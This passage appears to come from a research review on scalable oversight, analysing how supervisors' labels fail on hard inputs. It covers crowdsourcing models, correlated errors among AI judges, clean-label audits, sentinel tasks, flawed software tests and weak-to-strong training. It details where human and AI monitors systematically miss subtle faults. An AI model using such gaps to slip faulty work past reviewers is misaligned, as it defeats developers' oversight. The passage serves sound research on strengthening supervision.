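Models with explicit difficulty need an assumption to settle this. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) noted that it was unclear whether existing extensions of Dawid-Skene to item difficulty were identifiable. Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, use no formula for difficulty. They assume only that one ranking of workers by ability holds on every question and one ranking of questions by difficulty holds for every worker.

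This generality adds little to the achievable error. With n workers, d questions and a probability p that a given worker answers a given question, the best possible error is of order 1/(np) even under the Dawid-Skene model. Shah and colleagues prove that a least-squares estimator comes within a factor of log²d of this under their much weaker assumptions, though nobody knows how to compute it efficiently.

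The result is less useful for oversight because it assumes that every worker is right at least half the time on every question. Shah and colleagues need this assumption because reversing every true answer and replacing each worker's accuracy with one minus that accuracy leaves the data unchanged. If the reviewers are interchangeable, the same reversal works for any single question, so the assumption alone determines each answer. In the four-cell example, the assumption is false for hard positives, and the model would have to classify them as faulty code with a 30% reviewer error rate.

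The error measure also discounts hard questions. It weights each mistake by the average of (2a − 1)² over the workers, where a is a worker's accuracy on that question. A mistake where workers are right 95% of the time counts 81 times as much as one where they are right 55% of the time. This is fair when comparing algorithms, since no algorithm can do much with near-random answers, but a developer worried about subtle faults cares most about the questions that the measure gives little weight to.

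Han and colleagues use a formula from item response theory. The probability that rater j is right about item i is

λᵢ + (1 − λᵢ) · g(δᵢ(αⱼ − βᵢ)),

where g is the S-shaped curve described earlier, αⱼ is the rater's ability on items of that true class, βᵢ is the item's difficulty, δᵢ is how sharply the item separates able raters from weak ones, and λᵢ is the chance of guessing right. On both the X-rays and the sentences, the version with difficulty and sharpness but no guessing predicted held-out ratings best.

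Their model also has a mirror-image solution, which they exclude by requiring each rater's two error rates to sum to less than 1 on an item of average difficulty. This limit applies to raters and not to items, so a good rater can still be wrong more often than right about a very hard item. The model can therefore represent the hard positives correctly, but whether it does depends on what it assumes about difficulty.

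In the simplest version of the model, with no guessing and equal sharpness, reviewers with ability 2 on both classes are right 88% of the time about average code. If a piece of code has a pass rate of 0.30, it could be correct with a difficulty of 2.85 or faulty with a difficulty of 1.15. Both possibilities fit the marks equally well, however many marks there are. Han and colleagues assume in advance that difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This assumption makes a difficulty of 1.15 about 30 times as likely as one of 2.85, which is why the model calls the code faulty.

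Comparing reviewers of different ability could break the tie. Suppose weak reviewers pass a piece of code 10% of the time and strong ones 40%. The strong reviewers are then more accurate than the weak ones if the code is correct, and less accurate if it is faulty. If ability always improves accuracy, the code must be correct, even though most reviewers in both groups failed it. Shah and colleagues' model does assume that more able reviewers are more accurate, but it also assumes accuracy above one half, which rules out the right explanation here, that both groups are usually wrong. The approach also requires that ability improve accuracy on misleading code as well as on easy code, so it would fail for a fault that fools only reviewers skilled enough to follow the argument around it.

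More flexible models have the same problem. In *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) train a network to estimate a separate matrix for each annotator and input. The network learns from examples on which one label is so dominant that it is almost certainly the best answer, and they note that it extends to other examples if those share the same error pattern. As with anchor points, the selected examples would be easy ones, which don't share the hard positives' error pattern.

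### Borrowing labels from neighbouring inputs

When each input has only one label, Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, borrow the other two from similar inputs. They call a dataset clusterable if each input and its two nearest neighbours, measured in a network's internal representation, have the same true label. The three labels then work like three labels for one input. If p is the share of correct code, the chance that all three are passes is

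p(1 − e₊)³ + (1 − p)e₋³,

and similar equations hold for single labels and pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that, if T is the same for every input, these equations have a unique solution under mild conditions. The method needs neither anchor points nor knowledge of which class a cluster belongs to.

Clusterability is plausible for pictures. Liu and colleagues report that over 99% of inputs meet the condition when the representation is trained on clean labels, and around 80% when it is trained on noisy ones. Clusterability is less plausible for code, since a program with a subtle fault may have correct programs as its nearest neighbours.

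Even perfect clusterability wouldn't solve the four-cell example. If every input's neighbours came from its own cell, the three labels would have the same joint distribution as three reviewers' marks on one input. The method would then return the Dawid-Skene estimates again, with 42% of the code correct and error rates of 6% and 8%. Zhu and colleagues point out that a simple vote among neighbours fails when the neighbours' labels are wrong too, and they use the overall pattern of agreement instead. That helps if the wrong labels are scattered at random, but not if they share a cluster.

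In the earlier variant where reviewers fail 95% of hard positives, those inputs pass 5% of the time, the same rate as easy negatives. A cluster of them therefore looks like a cluster of only faulty code with a few labeling errors, and collecting more labels strengthens that impression.

Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating the matrix separately in each region when errors depend on the input. This has the same requirements as correction by difficulty level, so each region needs inputs of equal difficulty from both classes.

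Liu and colleagues also show that input features can replace extra labels if the features are informative and, given the true class, independent of each other and of the label. With K classes, K such features and one label are enough. For code, a feature such as length would violate this independence because it is related to how often reviewers err.

### How much do supervisors' errors overlap?

Researchers usually measure overlap by the correlation between judges' errors. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the number of effective votes is

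n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be equally precise. With ρ = 0 it equals n, and with positive ρ it can never exceed 1/ρ.

Most recent measurements are of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven developers decide how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority answer of 100 people as the truth. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt on product labels for online shops.

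| Judges | Number | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main dataset | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Four-cell example | 9 | 0.36 | 2.3 |

Errors in the invented example are about as correlated as those in real panels. In Kohli's study, all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The Dawid-Skene model reached 70.7% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote and 71.8% for the best single model. A larger panel doesn't help much either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models provided only about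 two effective votes on similar tasks.

It is less clear that difficulty causes this overlap. Kohli controlled for difficulty by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them, which explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, or 13.5% with finer groups. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard weaker models found each item, and the average correlation among six frontier models barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. But both studies measured difficulty using judges outside the panel. If the whole panel shares a blind spot on an item, that item is difficult for the panel even if people or weaker models find it easy.

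Some of the overlap may also come from wrong reference labels, since accurate judges will all be marked wrong on an item whose recorded answer is wrong. If judges err independently on 5% of items and 3% of the reference labels are wrong, the judges' apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the reference labels hardly changed the correlation for the ten open-model judges. But those judges erred on more than a third of the items, so the result is less reassuring for frontier models that err on only 8%.

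The shared errors are also biased in one direction. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two AI judges shared about two thirds of their errors when marking answers to riddles, and were lenient towards the strongest models. Both accepted 9.0% of the answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected. Where the judges disagreed, human annotators also disagreed 8.4 times as often as elsewhere, so disagreement between the judges is a useful sign of difficulty, but it can't flag the answers that both wrongly accepted.

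There is much less evidence about people. Kohli estimates that human panels have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, roughly twice as many as the AI panel. But the estimate comes from simulated panels of ten, with labels drawn at random from the 100 human answers to each item, and it treats the majority of those 100 answers as the truth. The majority is therefore never counted as wrong, so the estimate can't show whether errors made by a majority are less common among people than among models. The programmers who accepted the incorrect assertion about the two lists clearly shared an error of this kind.

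### What a diverse panel would have to achieve

Models from different developers still make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. *SynthAVE* found a lower correlation across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53), but a correlation of 0.34 still limits a panel to about three effective votes. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors.

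Mixing strong and weak judges worked better. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07, and adding five open models to six frontier ones raised the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. Majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% with 1.4 effective votes. The mixed panel was the best on a second dataset, about safety. Li, Yu and Li found that replacing up to two strong but redundant models in a small panel with weaker ones made the panel more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

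Low correlation is therefore the wrong target. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of the judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. A majority vote is right about the hard positives only if the judges' average error rate on them is below one half. If half of a large panel mislabels them 70% of the time, the other half must mislabel them less than 30% of the time. A second group that mislabels them 40% of the time would be much better than the first, but the majority would still be wrong.

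The developer can't confirm from the marks that a new group is good enough. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI, treats a correct label and a shared bias as two possible explanations for agreement, and updates the probability of each as new judgments arrive. A new group that shares the old group's bias produces more agreement, which fits both explanations. A group without that bias at least makes the problem visible. If one group passes 30% of a set of programs that all have the same definite answer and the other passes 80%, one group must be mostly wrong, but the developer can't tell which from the marks.

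## Clean labels for a sample of hard inputs

A clean label is a true label from a better source than the supervisor, such as an expert with more time. With seven marks per input, the developer in the four-cell example could already group the code by pass rate, but couldn't tell which groups contained correct code. If an expert confirms that one piece with a pass rate of 0.30 is correct, the developer can conclude that the rest of its group is correct too, provided everything in the group has the same true label.

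Clean labels also help when each piece of code has only one mark. Suppose an expert identifies 100 hard positives and reviewers had failed 70 of them. The developer can then estimate the reviewers' error rate on hard positives at about 70% by counting, without any anchor points. When the learner saw code without its specification, the anchor estimator put the reviewers' error rate on correct code at 26%, but an expert who has the specifications would find the true rate of 10%. Counting doesn't require irreducible classes either, because an expert can count the correct pieces in a sample of failed code no matter how much the classes overlap.

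*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* turns such counts into decisions. A large set of marks gives the pass rate at each input, and a small expert-checked set gives the error rates. Setting the clean posterior to one half in the usual identity shows that an input is more likely correct than faulty when its pass rate exceeds

½ − (e₊(x) − e₋(x))/2.

In the example, this threshold is 0.50 on easy code and 0.50 − (0.70 − 0.10)/2 = 0.20 on hard code. The hard-code threshold lies between the hard positives at 0.30 and the hard negatives at 0.10, so every cell gets the right label. Because the estimates are imperfect, the method leaves a margin around the threshold. Inputs inside the margin either go to an expert or get a label drawn at random according to their estimated probabilities.

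This works only if the checks cover every level of difficulty, the better source is right about the hard inputs, and the error rates found with it also hold for unchecked inputs at the same level. Correction with one matrix per difficulty level also has to meet the last requirement. For example, if reviewers fail 60% of one half of the hard positives and 80% of the other half, the average of 70% still puts the threshold at 0.20, which is exactly the pass rate of the second half.

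The method also assumes that the two error rates sum to less than 1 at every input. The developer can test this assumption with clean labels, but not with marks alone. In the variant where reviewers fail 95% of hard positives and pass 10% of hard negatives, the sum is 1.05, so a lower pass rate indicates correct code. But the developer would need about 220 checked pieces of each class for the excess over 1 to reach two standard errors.

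### What the checks cost

The standard error of an error rate e measured on n inputs is √(e(1 − e)/n). With 100 hard positives and an error rate of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. Hard positives are a tenth of the inputs in the four-cell example, so an expert who draws inputs at random has to check about 1,000 to find 100 of them. A developer who can recognise hard code in advance needs only about 200 checks.

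| Inputs the expert checks | Checks | Hard positives found | Apparent error rate on hard positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code, at random | 200 | 20 | 70% ± 10 |
| All code, at random | 1,000 | 100 | 70% ± 4.6 |
| Hard code, at random | 200 | 100 | 70% ± 4.6 |
| Hard code that reviewers failed | 200 | 88 | 100% |
| Easy code | 1,000 | 0 | No estimate |

The developer has to check samples of both the hard code that failed and the hard code that passed, and weight the two. If they checked only failures, every correct piece they found would be a wrong rejection, so the error rate on correct code would appear to be 100%. About 44% of the hard failures and 75% of the hard passes are correct. Since 80% of hard code fails, wrongly failed pieces make up 0.8 × 44% = 35% of all hard code, and rightly passed pieces make up 0.2 × 75% = 15%. The error rate on correct hard code is therefore 35/50 =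 70% again.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, shows how much the weighting can matter. Reviewers rechecked the audit's labels on 90 of 1,400 tasks, sampling more heavily from the categories where the audit had reported problems. They overturned two labels, a raw error rate of 2.2%. Both came from a category of 149 tasks, of which they had sampled 25, so the weighted error rate is (149/1,400) × (2/25) = 0.85%. They found no errors among 40 tasks that the audit had cleared, which is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7% for such tasks.

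Using confidence to choose which labels to check can also miss errors. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses an AI model's confidence to decide which of its labels a person should verify. This saves effort when the model's errors are mostly in its low-confidence labels. But the Python programmers were about as confident about the incorrect assertions as about the correct ones, so selecting by their confidence would have missed many of their errors.

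The number of checks needed depends on the purpose. For classification, 100 hard positives and 100 hard negatives are plenty, because the standard error of the threshold at 0.20 is under 3 points and the two pass rates are each 10 points away from it. Estimating what share of hard code is correct is much harder, because the correction formula divides by 1 − 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.20, which magnifies every error. The same 200 checks give a corrected share of 50% with a standard error of 14 points, while counting the expert's labels gives the same share with a standard error of 3.5 points.

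*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for AI judges, using error rates from a checked sample. It improves on simple counting when the developer moves to a new set of inputs with a different share of correct answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) deliberately changed that share and found that the correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. A change in difficulty can cause a larger error. When the share of hard code doubled, the estimate was 42% although the true value was 50%.

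Small samples can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had three checked examples of one class in a film dataset, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), 48 checked answers for each version of a system were too few to tell the versions apart. More checks would have narrowed the interval, but the comparison would still have assumed that error rates measured on the checked answers hold for the rest. That assumption can fail whenever the system changes, so a judge that misses more of a stronger model's errors needs a new sample of checked answers for each model.

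### Test questions and sentinel tasks

Many labelling companies already mix questions with known answers into their workers' tasks. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends a few tens of such questions, up to about a hundred. They should have certain answers and follow the same distribution as the other items. If a company uses agreement among its workers to decide which answers are certain, the questions it selects will be mostly easy and so won't follow that distribution. In the four-cell example, easy test questions would show an error rate of 5% for each class, the same misleading figure the anchor estimator gives. A hundred questions drawn at random would contain about ten hard positives, enough to signal a problem, but the estimated error rate on them would have a standard error of 14 percentage points.

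When workers review the answers of an AI system that is nearly always right, test questions become less informative, because a worker who accepts every answer passes almost all of them. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the AI's accuracy also makes careful work expensive to buy. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, and suppose a worker who puts in effort e catches a share e of its mistakes, at a personal cost of e²/2. If the company pays R for each correct answer, the worker gains pR for each unit of effort and chooses e = pR. To get workers to catch half of the AI's mistakes, the company has to pay 50 per correct answer when the AI errs 1% of the time and 500 when it errs 0.1% of the time, though full effort costs a worker only 0.5. Paying only for correct answers to ordinary test questions doesn't help, since the AI is usually right on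 those too. Yin and colleagues show that under any rule based only on accuracy, the necessary payment grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero, as long as payments can't be negative.

Their solution is to add sentinel tasks, in which the company knows the right answer and shows the worker a wrong one. If a share ρ of tasks are sentinels and the worker earns a bonus b for correcting one, the worker chooses e = ρb, whatever the AI's accuracy. With 10% sentinels and a bonus of 5, workers catch half the mistakes, and the company pays an average bonus of 0.25 per task.

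Sentinel tasks also measure how often reviewers miss errors, but the figure applies to real errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to find. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's answers, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce unnatural errors, or reusing genuine AI errors that people have corrected. They say that reused errors preserve the natural distribution of AI failures, but this is true only if people catch easy and hard errors equally often. If the labels in the four-cell example are swapped so that it describes missed errors, reviewers catch 95% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones. Hard errors are then 20% of all errors but only 7% of those caught. Sentinels built from the caught errors would give a miss rate of 10%, when the true rate is 18%.

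Yin and colleagues also mention adding tasks that the AI is known to get wrong, but consider this less suitable because it changes the mix of inputs. Extra hard tasks do help in measuring error rates, provided the developer weights the results. The bonus is less useful on hard inputs. In the model, a worker who makes full effort catches every mistake, so it describes careless reviewers better than reviewers who can't see the fault.

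### Choosing between supervisors with few clean labels

A developer with several weak supervisors may want clean labels only to decide which supervisors to train on. Li and Cai, who call clean labels "anchors", study this choice under squared error for students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. Unlabelled data isn't enough to make the choice, because the best training mixture differs between their two indistinguishable worlds. The first supervisor's weight is 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other, and the second supervisor gets the rest.

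A few clean labels can settle it, because so little is missing. Let a and b be the predictions of students trained on two different supervisors. The difference between their mean squared errors is

average of a² − average of b² − 2 × average of Y(a − b).

The developer can compute the first two averages from unlabelled inputs. Only the last involves the true labels, and it is a single number however many features the student has. With m supervisors, at most m − 1 such numbers are unknown. These are the unresolved directions, and their effective number d can be smaller if the developer knows exactly how the supervisors' training turned true values into labels.

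Li and Cai prove that n clean labels reduce the expected loss from a wrong mixture to at most vd/n, where v bounds the mean squared label after subtracting what the developer already knows. No method can improve on the rate d/n in the worst case. For example, with three supervisors (d = 2) and v = 1, 200 clean labels limit the expected loss to 0.01. In simulations with d = 2, 4 and 8, the loss times n was 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65 times the noise variance, close to the theory.

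Few clean labels are needed because they only have to identify the best mixture of supervisors. The weights in a mixture sum to 1, so an error that every supervisor shares remains in every mixture. If all the reviewers wrongly reject most hard positives, clean labels can identify the least bad combination of reviewers, but the student may still learn to reject that code. The labeled inputs are also chosen at random, so they may not include rare ones. A kind of fault that affects 0.1% of the code has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 random checks. Li and Cai show that such gaps can dominate the loss when the true values in rare regions are extreme enough, though all of their experiments use synthetic data.

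### Experts, outcomes and mechanical checks

Labels from experts can also be wrong on hard inputs. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. One set came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by domain experts. GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong on every attempt at 98 of that set's 202 physics questions. The physicists found that 86 of those 98 had a wrong reference answer or a flawed question. Four more were grading errors, and only eight were mistakes by the model. As in Guo's study of pictures, selecting the items that a strong model failed mostly turned up bad labels.

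A second review doesn't always settle which answer is correct. *HLE-Verified* (2026) rechecked the same exam, and some questions remained disputed. It also cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

An expert who shares the supervisor's errors will underestimate the supervisor's error rate. Suppose reviewers wrongly fail 70 of 100 hard positives and the expert agrees with half of those failures. The expert then recognises only 65 correct pieces, of which reviewers failed 35, so the measured error rate is 54% instead of 70%. More checks by the same expert would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. Errors of this size can still leave the decisions unchanged, because the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.27 and the hard positives, at 0.30, remain just above it.

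Experts should also judge without seeing the supervisor's mark, as the CyberGym reviewers did. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the AI judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards that verdict.

A developer can instead wait for outcomes. Code that passes review may crash a month later, and a patient's later illness may show that a scan was misread. Outcomes are useful for hard inputs because they don't depend on anyone's ability to judge the input. But they are usually available only for inputs that somebody accepted. If the developer deploys only the code that passes review, the hard positives that reviewers rejected never produce outcomes. Every hard positive with an outcome is then one the reviewers judged correctly, so the measured error rate on hard positives would be zero. To avoid this, the developer has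 to run a random sample of the rejected code, perhaps in an isolated test system. A subtle fault may also stay hidden for years, and by then the reviewers and the models they review may have changed.

Mechanical checks are faster than human ones and aren't affected by fatigue. When a proof checker accepts a proof that a program meets a formal specification, the program meets it, even if no human can follow the argument. The converse doesn't hold, because a correct program may have no proof yet. The formal specification may also differ from what the customer wanted. Simpler checkers can reject correct answers written in an unfamiliar form. On PHYBench, one of the six physics benchmarks, the automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer wrote the same quantity as √6P/18. The physicists traced 40 of the 56 failures they reviewed there to the grader.

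Software tests are the most common mechanical check in AI training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a large collection of them. Each SWE-Gym task gives a coding agent a software project and a description of a problem, and hidden tests determine whether the agent's fix earns a reward. SWE-Gym's creators had confirmed that the reference fix passes the tests and that the original code fails them, but they had not confirmed that other correct fixes pass.

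For each requirement in the tests, two AI models judged whether it could reject a correct fix. If either thought so, AI agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the description, and ran the tests on it. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 judged tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. About half of these verdicts involved behaviour that the description never asked for. In a sample of 512 original tasks, the share was 74% among tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts and 20% among those it sometimes solved. (In the pool of 1,413 tasks behind that sample, the shares were 71% and 18%.)

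A task that the model never solves may have faulty tests, or it may just be hard. Zhang and colleagues separated the two with a repair experiment. They added the missing requirement to the task description, left the tests alone in nearly every case, and let the model try again. The average number of successes out of eight rose by 2.1 on 154 repaired tasks, and changed by 0.0 on 92 unchanged tasks that they retested. In one task, adding one sentence took the model from no successes to seven. A model that lacked the skill to solve these tasks would have gained much less from being told the requirement. The added sentences could also have given away part of the solution, so two AI models checked them for leaks. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed every check, and the improvement may not be typical of the others.

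The audit's verdicts rest partly on the judgments of AI models. Two of the researchers examined 45 of the flagged requirements without seeing the verdicts, and both agreed with the audit on 33. These were all 8 from tasks the model never solved and 25 of the 37 from tasks it sometimes solved. The contrast between the two kinds of task is therefore more reliable than the overall figure of 55%. It also appears in earlier human labels of the same collection, at 61% against 21%.

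The tests also accept wrong fixes. At least 26% of the distinct fixes that passed were wrong, and this share did not depend strongly on difficulty, ranging from 19% to 36%. A developer who used these tests as the better source of labels would get both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, with the wrong rejections concentrated where the supervisor most needs checking. Auditing the tests helped. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks, while simply dropping the tasks that the model never solved brought no such gain. The AI models used in the audit cost at least $1.30 per task, excluding some of the agents' work.

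### When nobody can label the hardest inputs

Sometimes no better source of labels exists. Ansari and colleagues could audit only 56 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, because they lacked experts in the remaining subfields. They kept 54 of the 56, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.5% on those. If the other 14 problems are all sound, its score on all 68 could be between 69% and 90%.

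A developer can use the same reasoning to bound overall accuracy. If an expert can check everything except the hardest 2% of inputs, and a model is right on 99% of the rest, its overall accuracy is between 97% and 99%. That may be good enough for ordinary use, but the model's accuracy on the hardest 2% could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The developer could extrapolate reviewers' accuracy from easier levels, but the result would depend on the model used. Suppose reviewers are right 95%, 88% and 73% of the time at three increasing difficulty levels. The simplest item-response model can fit these figures and predict accuracy far below 50% at the next level. GLAD can fit them equally well, but it never predicts accuracy below 50% for such reviewers. The developer would need clean labels from the next level to find out whether most reviewers are wrong there.

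Planted faults can slightly extend the range of inputs with clean labels, because whoever plants a fault knows where it is even if no expert could find it. A developer can then measure how often reviewers miss faults that are too hard for any available judge. This works only for kinds of fault that someone knows how to plant, in code that was already correct, and nobody may have thought of the faults that would worry the developer most. For those, the developer can have the supervisor abstain, or replace the question with one the supervisor can answer, as debate tries to do.

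## Asking supervisors only what they can judge

Suppose the supervisor in the four-cell example declines to mark any hard code. The developer then has marks for 80% of the inputs, with a 5% error rate in both classes. All three classical conditions hold for these inputs, so the anchor estimator returns the right error rates, and the correction formula gives every easy piece of code its true label.

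The other 20% of the code now has no labels instead of wrong ones. The developer no longer needs to assume anything about how the supervisor errs on hard code, but must assume that a student that has learned the right rule on easy code will apply the same rule to hard code.

Partial abstention doesn't help much. If reviewers skip four out of five hard pieces at random, they still fail 70% of the hard positives they mark, so a student that learns the majority mark still rejects all hard positives. Reviewers need to abstain only on code they would misjudge more often than not, but they may not know which code that is. For example, confidence would have been a poor guide for the Python programmers.

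### Easy labels fit several rules

Even perfect labels on easy code leave the right rule for hard code open. In the four-cell example, all of the following rules classify every easy piece correctly:

| Rule the student might learn | Hard positives | Hard negatives | Accuracy on all code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass code that meets the specification | Pass | Fail | 100% |
| Pass code without an obvious fault | Pass | Pass | 90% |
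| Pass code that most reviewers would pass | Fail | Fail | 90% |

More easy marks can't separate these rules, because they give the same answers on easy code. Which rule the student learns depends on its earlier training and on which is simplest for it to learn. Abstention still has one advantage over marking everything, because it removes the supervisor's marks on hard positives, seven in ten of which counted against the correct rule.

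Experiments have produced conflicting results on how well models trained on easy questions do on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Hase and colleagues in which models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones, but it reports weaker generalization in its own experiments. The researchers estimated the difficulty of each question in six benchmarks by fitting the simplest item-response model to recorded answers from thousands of language models. They then sorted each benchmark into ten equal bins by difficulty and trained seven models on one bin at a time. The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training and test bins grew, and sometimes a model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, a model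 trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins but quickly got worse in the harder half.

These results are about what is hard for models, which may differ from what is hard for a supervisor. Kordi and colleagues found little correlation between their difficulty scores and human measures such as school grade. The number of reasoning steps, for example, correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. Code that reviewers misjudge may therefore be fairly easy for the student, which would then not have to extend the rule as far. The hardest bins may also contain many wrong reference answers, which would hide some of the improvement. Guo found this problem among the pictures that every classifier failed. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters.

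A developer could try to settle the matter by testing the student on hard code, but that requires true labels for hard code. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI systems that do safety research. A developer might want a system that can design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest, but train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests because predictions are easier to score. If nobody can reliably judge the experiment designs, nobody can measure whether the training made the system better at designing them. The paper describes two ways forward: a theory good enough to predict how training generalises, or a better way to judge the hard task.

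### A student that learns hard cases from a guessing teacher

In one simplified setting, the right extension is provable. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies inputs made of three patches, two with signals about the label and one with noise. Signals are either easy or hard, and an input can have only easy signals, only hard signals, or one of each.

The teacher is a linear network, which adds up the evidence from the patches. A hard signal indicates the same class whether its sign is plus or minus, but the two signs push a linear network's output in opposite directions, whatever weight it gives the signal. Oh and colleagues prove that any such teacher is wrong exactly half the time on inputs with only hard signals. The student has a second layer and can use separate filters for the two signs, so it can represent the correct rule.

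The student learns that rule from the inputs with both kinds of signal. The teacher labels these correctly using the easy signal, so the student sees the hard signal paired with a correct label. On inputs with only hard signals, the teacher's labels are random guesses that are right half the time, and their effects on the student roughly cancel. If these inputs make up a share p of the data, the teacher's error rate is about p/2. Oh and colleagues prove that the student's error rate approaches zero with enough data. With too little data, the student memorises noise and its error rate is at least 0.12p.

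The proof requires inputs with both signals to be common enough relative to those with only hard signals. It also requires the easy signals to be easier to learn, through some combination of strength and frequency. When data is abundant, the developer has to stop training early. If training stops at the right moment, the student predicts the true label even for the training inputs that the teacher got wrong. In simulations with 20,000 examples, the student became almost perfect and then, with further training, fell back towards the teacher's accuracy as it fitted the wrong labels.

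An experiment with pictures gave a smaller improvement. Oh and colleagues put two handwritten digits side by side, either both even or both odd, and dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard to see. The teacher could tell even pairs from odd ones about 86% of the time. Students reached 85% accuracy when trained on 500 of its labels, 88% with 1,000 or 1,500, and less than 87% with 2,500. The standard deviation between runs was often as large as these differences.

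For code, the useful inputs would be functions that contain both an obvious fault and a subtle one. Reviewers fail them because of the obvious fault, and the student can learn that the subtle one also goes with failure. But the theorem assumes that the teacher guesses without bias on the inputs it can't judge, and reviewers may be biased on those. In the version of the four-cell example where the supervisor misses faults, reviewers fail 95% of the code with an obvious fault but only 30% of the code whose only fault is subtle. At the start of training, when every example counts about equally, each function with both faults pushes the student towards the right rule with a net weight of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Each function with only the subtle fault pushes it away with a net weight of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The student therefore starts out in the right direction if functions with both faults are at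 least 44% as common as those with only the subtle one. With more training, though, a capable student can learn to tell the two kinds apart and copy the reviewers' usual verdict on each.

Letting reviewers abstain could help. If they skipped code whose only fault is subtle, the misleading marks would disappear. The useful marks would remain, because reviewers would still fail code that has both a subtle fault and an obvious one. This wouldn't work for a subtle fault that never appears alongside an obvious one.

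### Choosing which labels to trust

A developer can also let the supervisor mark everything and then discard the marks that seem unreliable. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, do this with a language model as the weak teacher. They record whether the teacher correctly answers questions with known answers, then train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal state at the end of an answer whether that answer is correct. On new questions, the network gives each of the teacher's answers a trust score, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

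The table compares students trained on trusted labels with students trained on the same number of ordinary weak labels or true labels. Each figure is the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Task and student | Teacher | Untrained student | Ordinary weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
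| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

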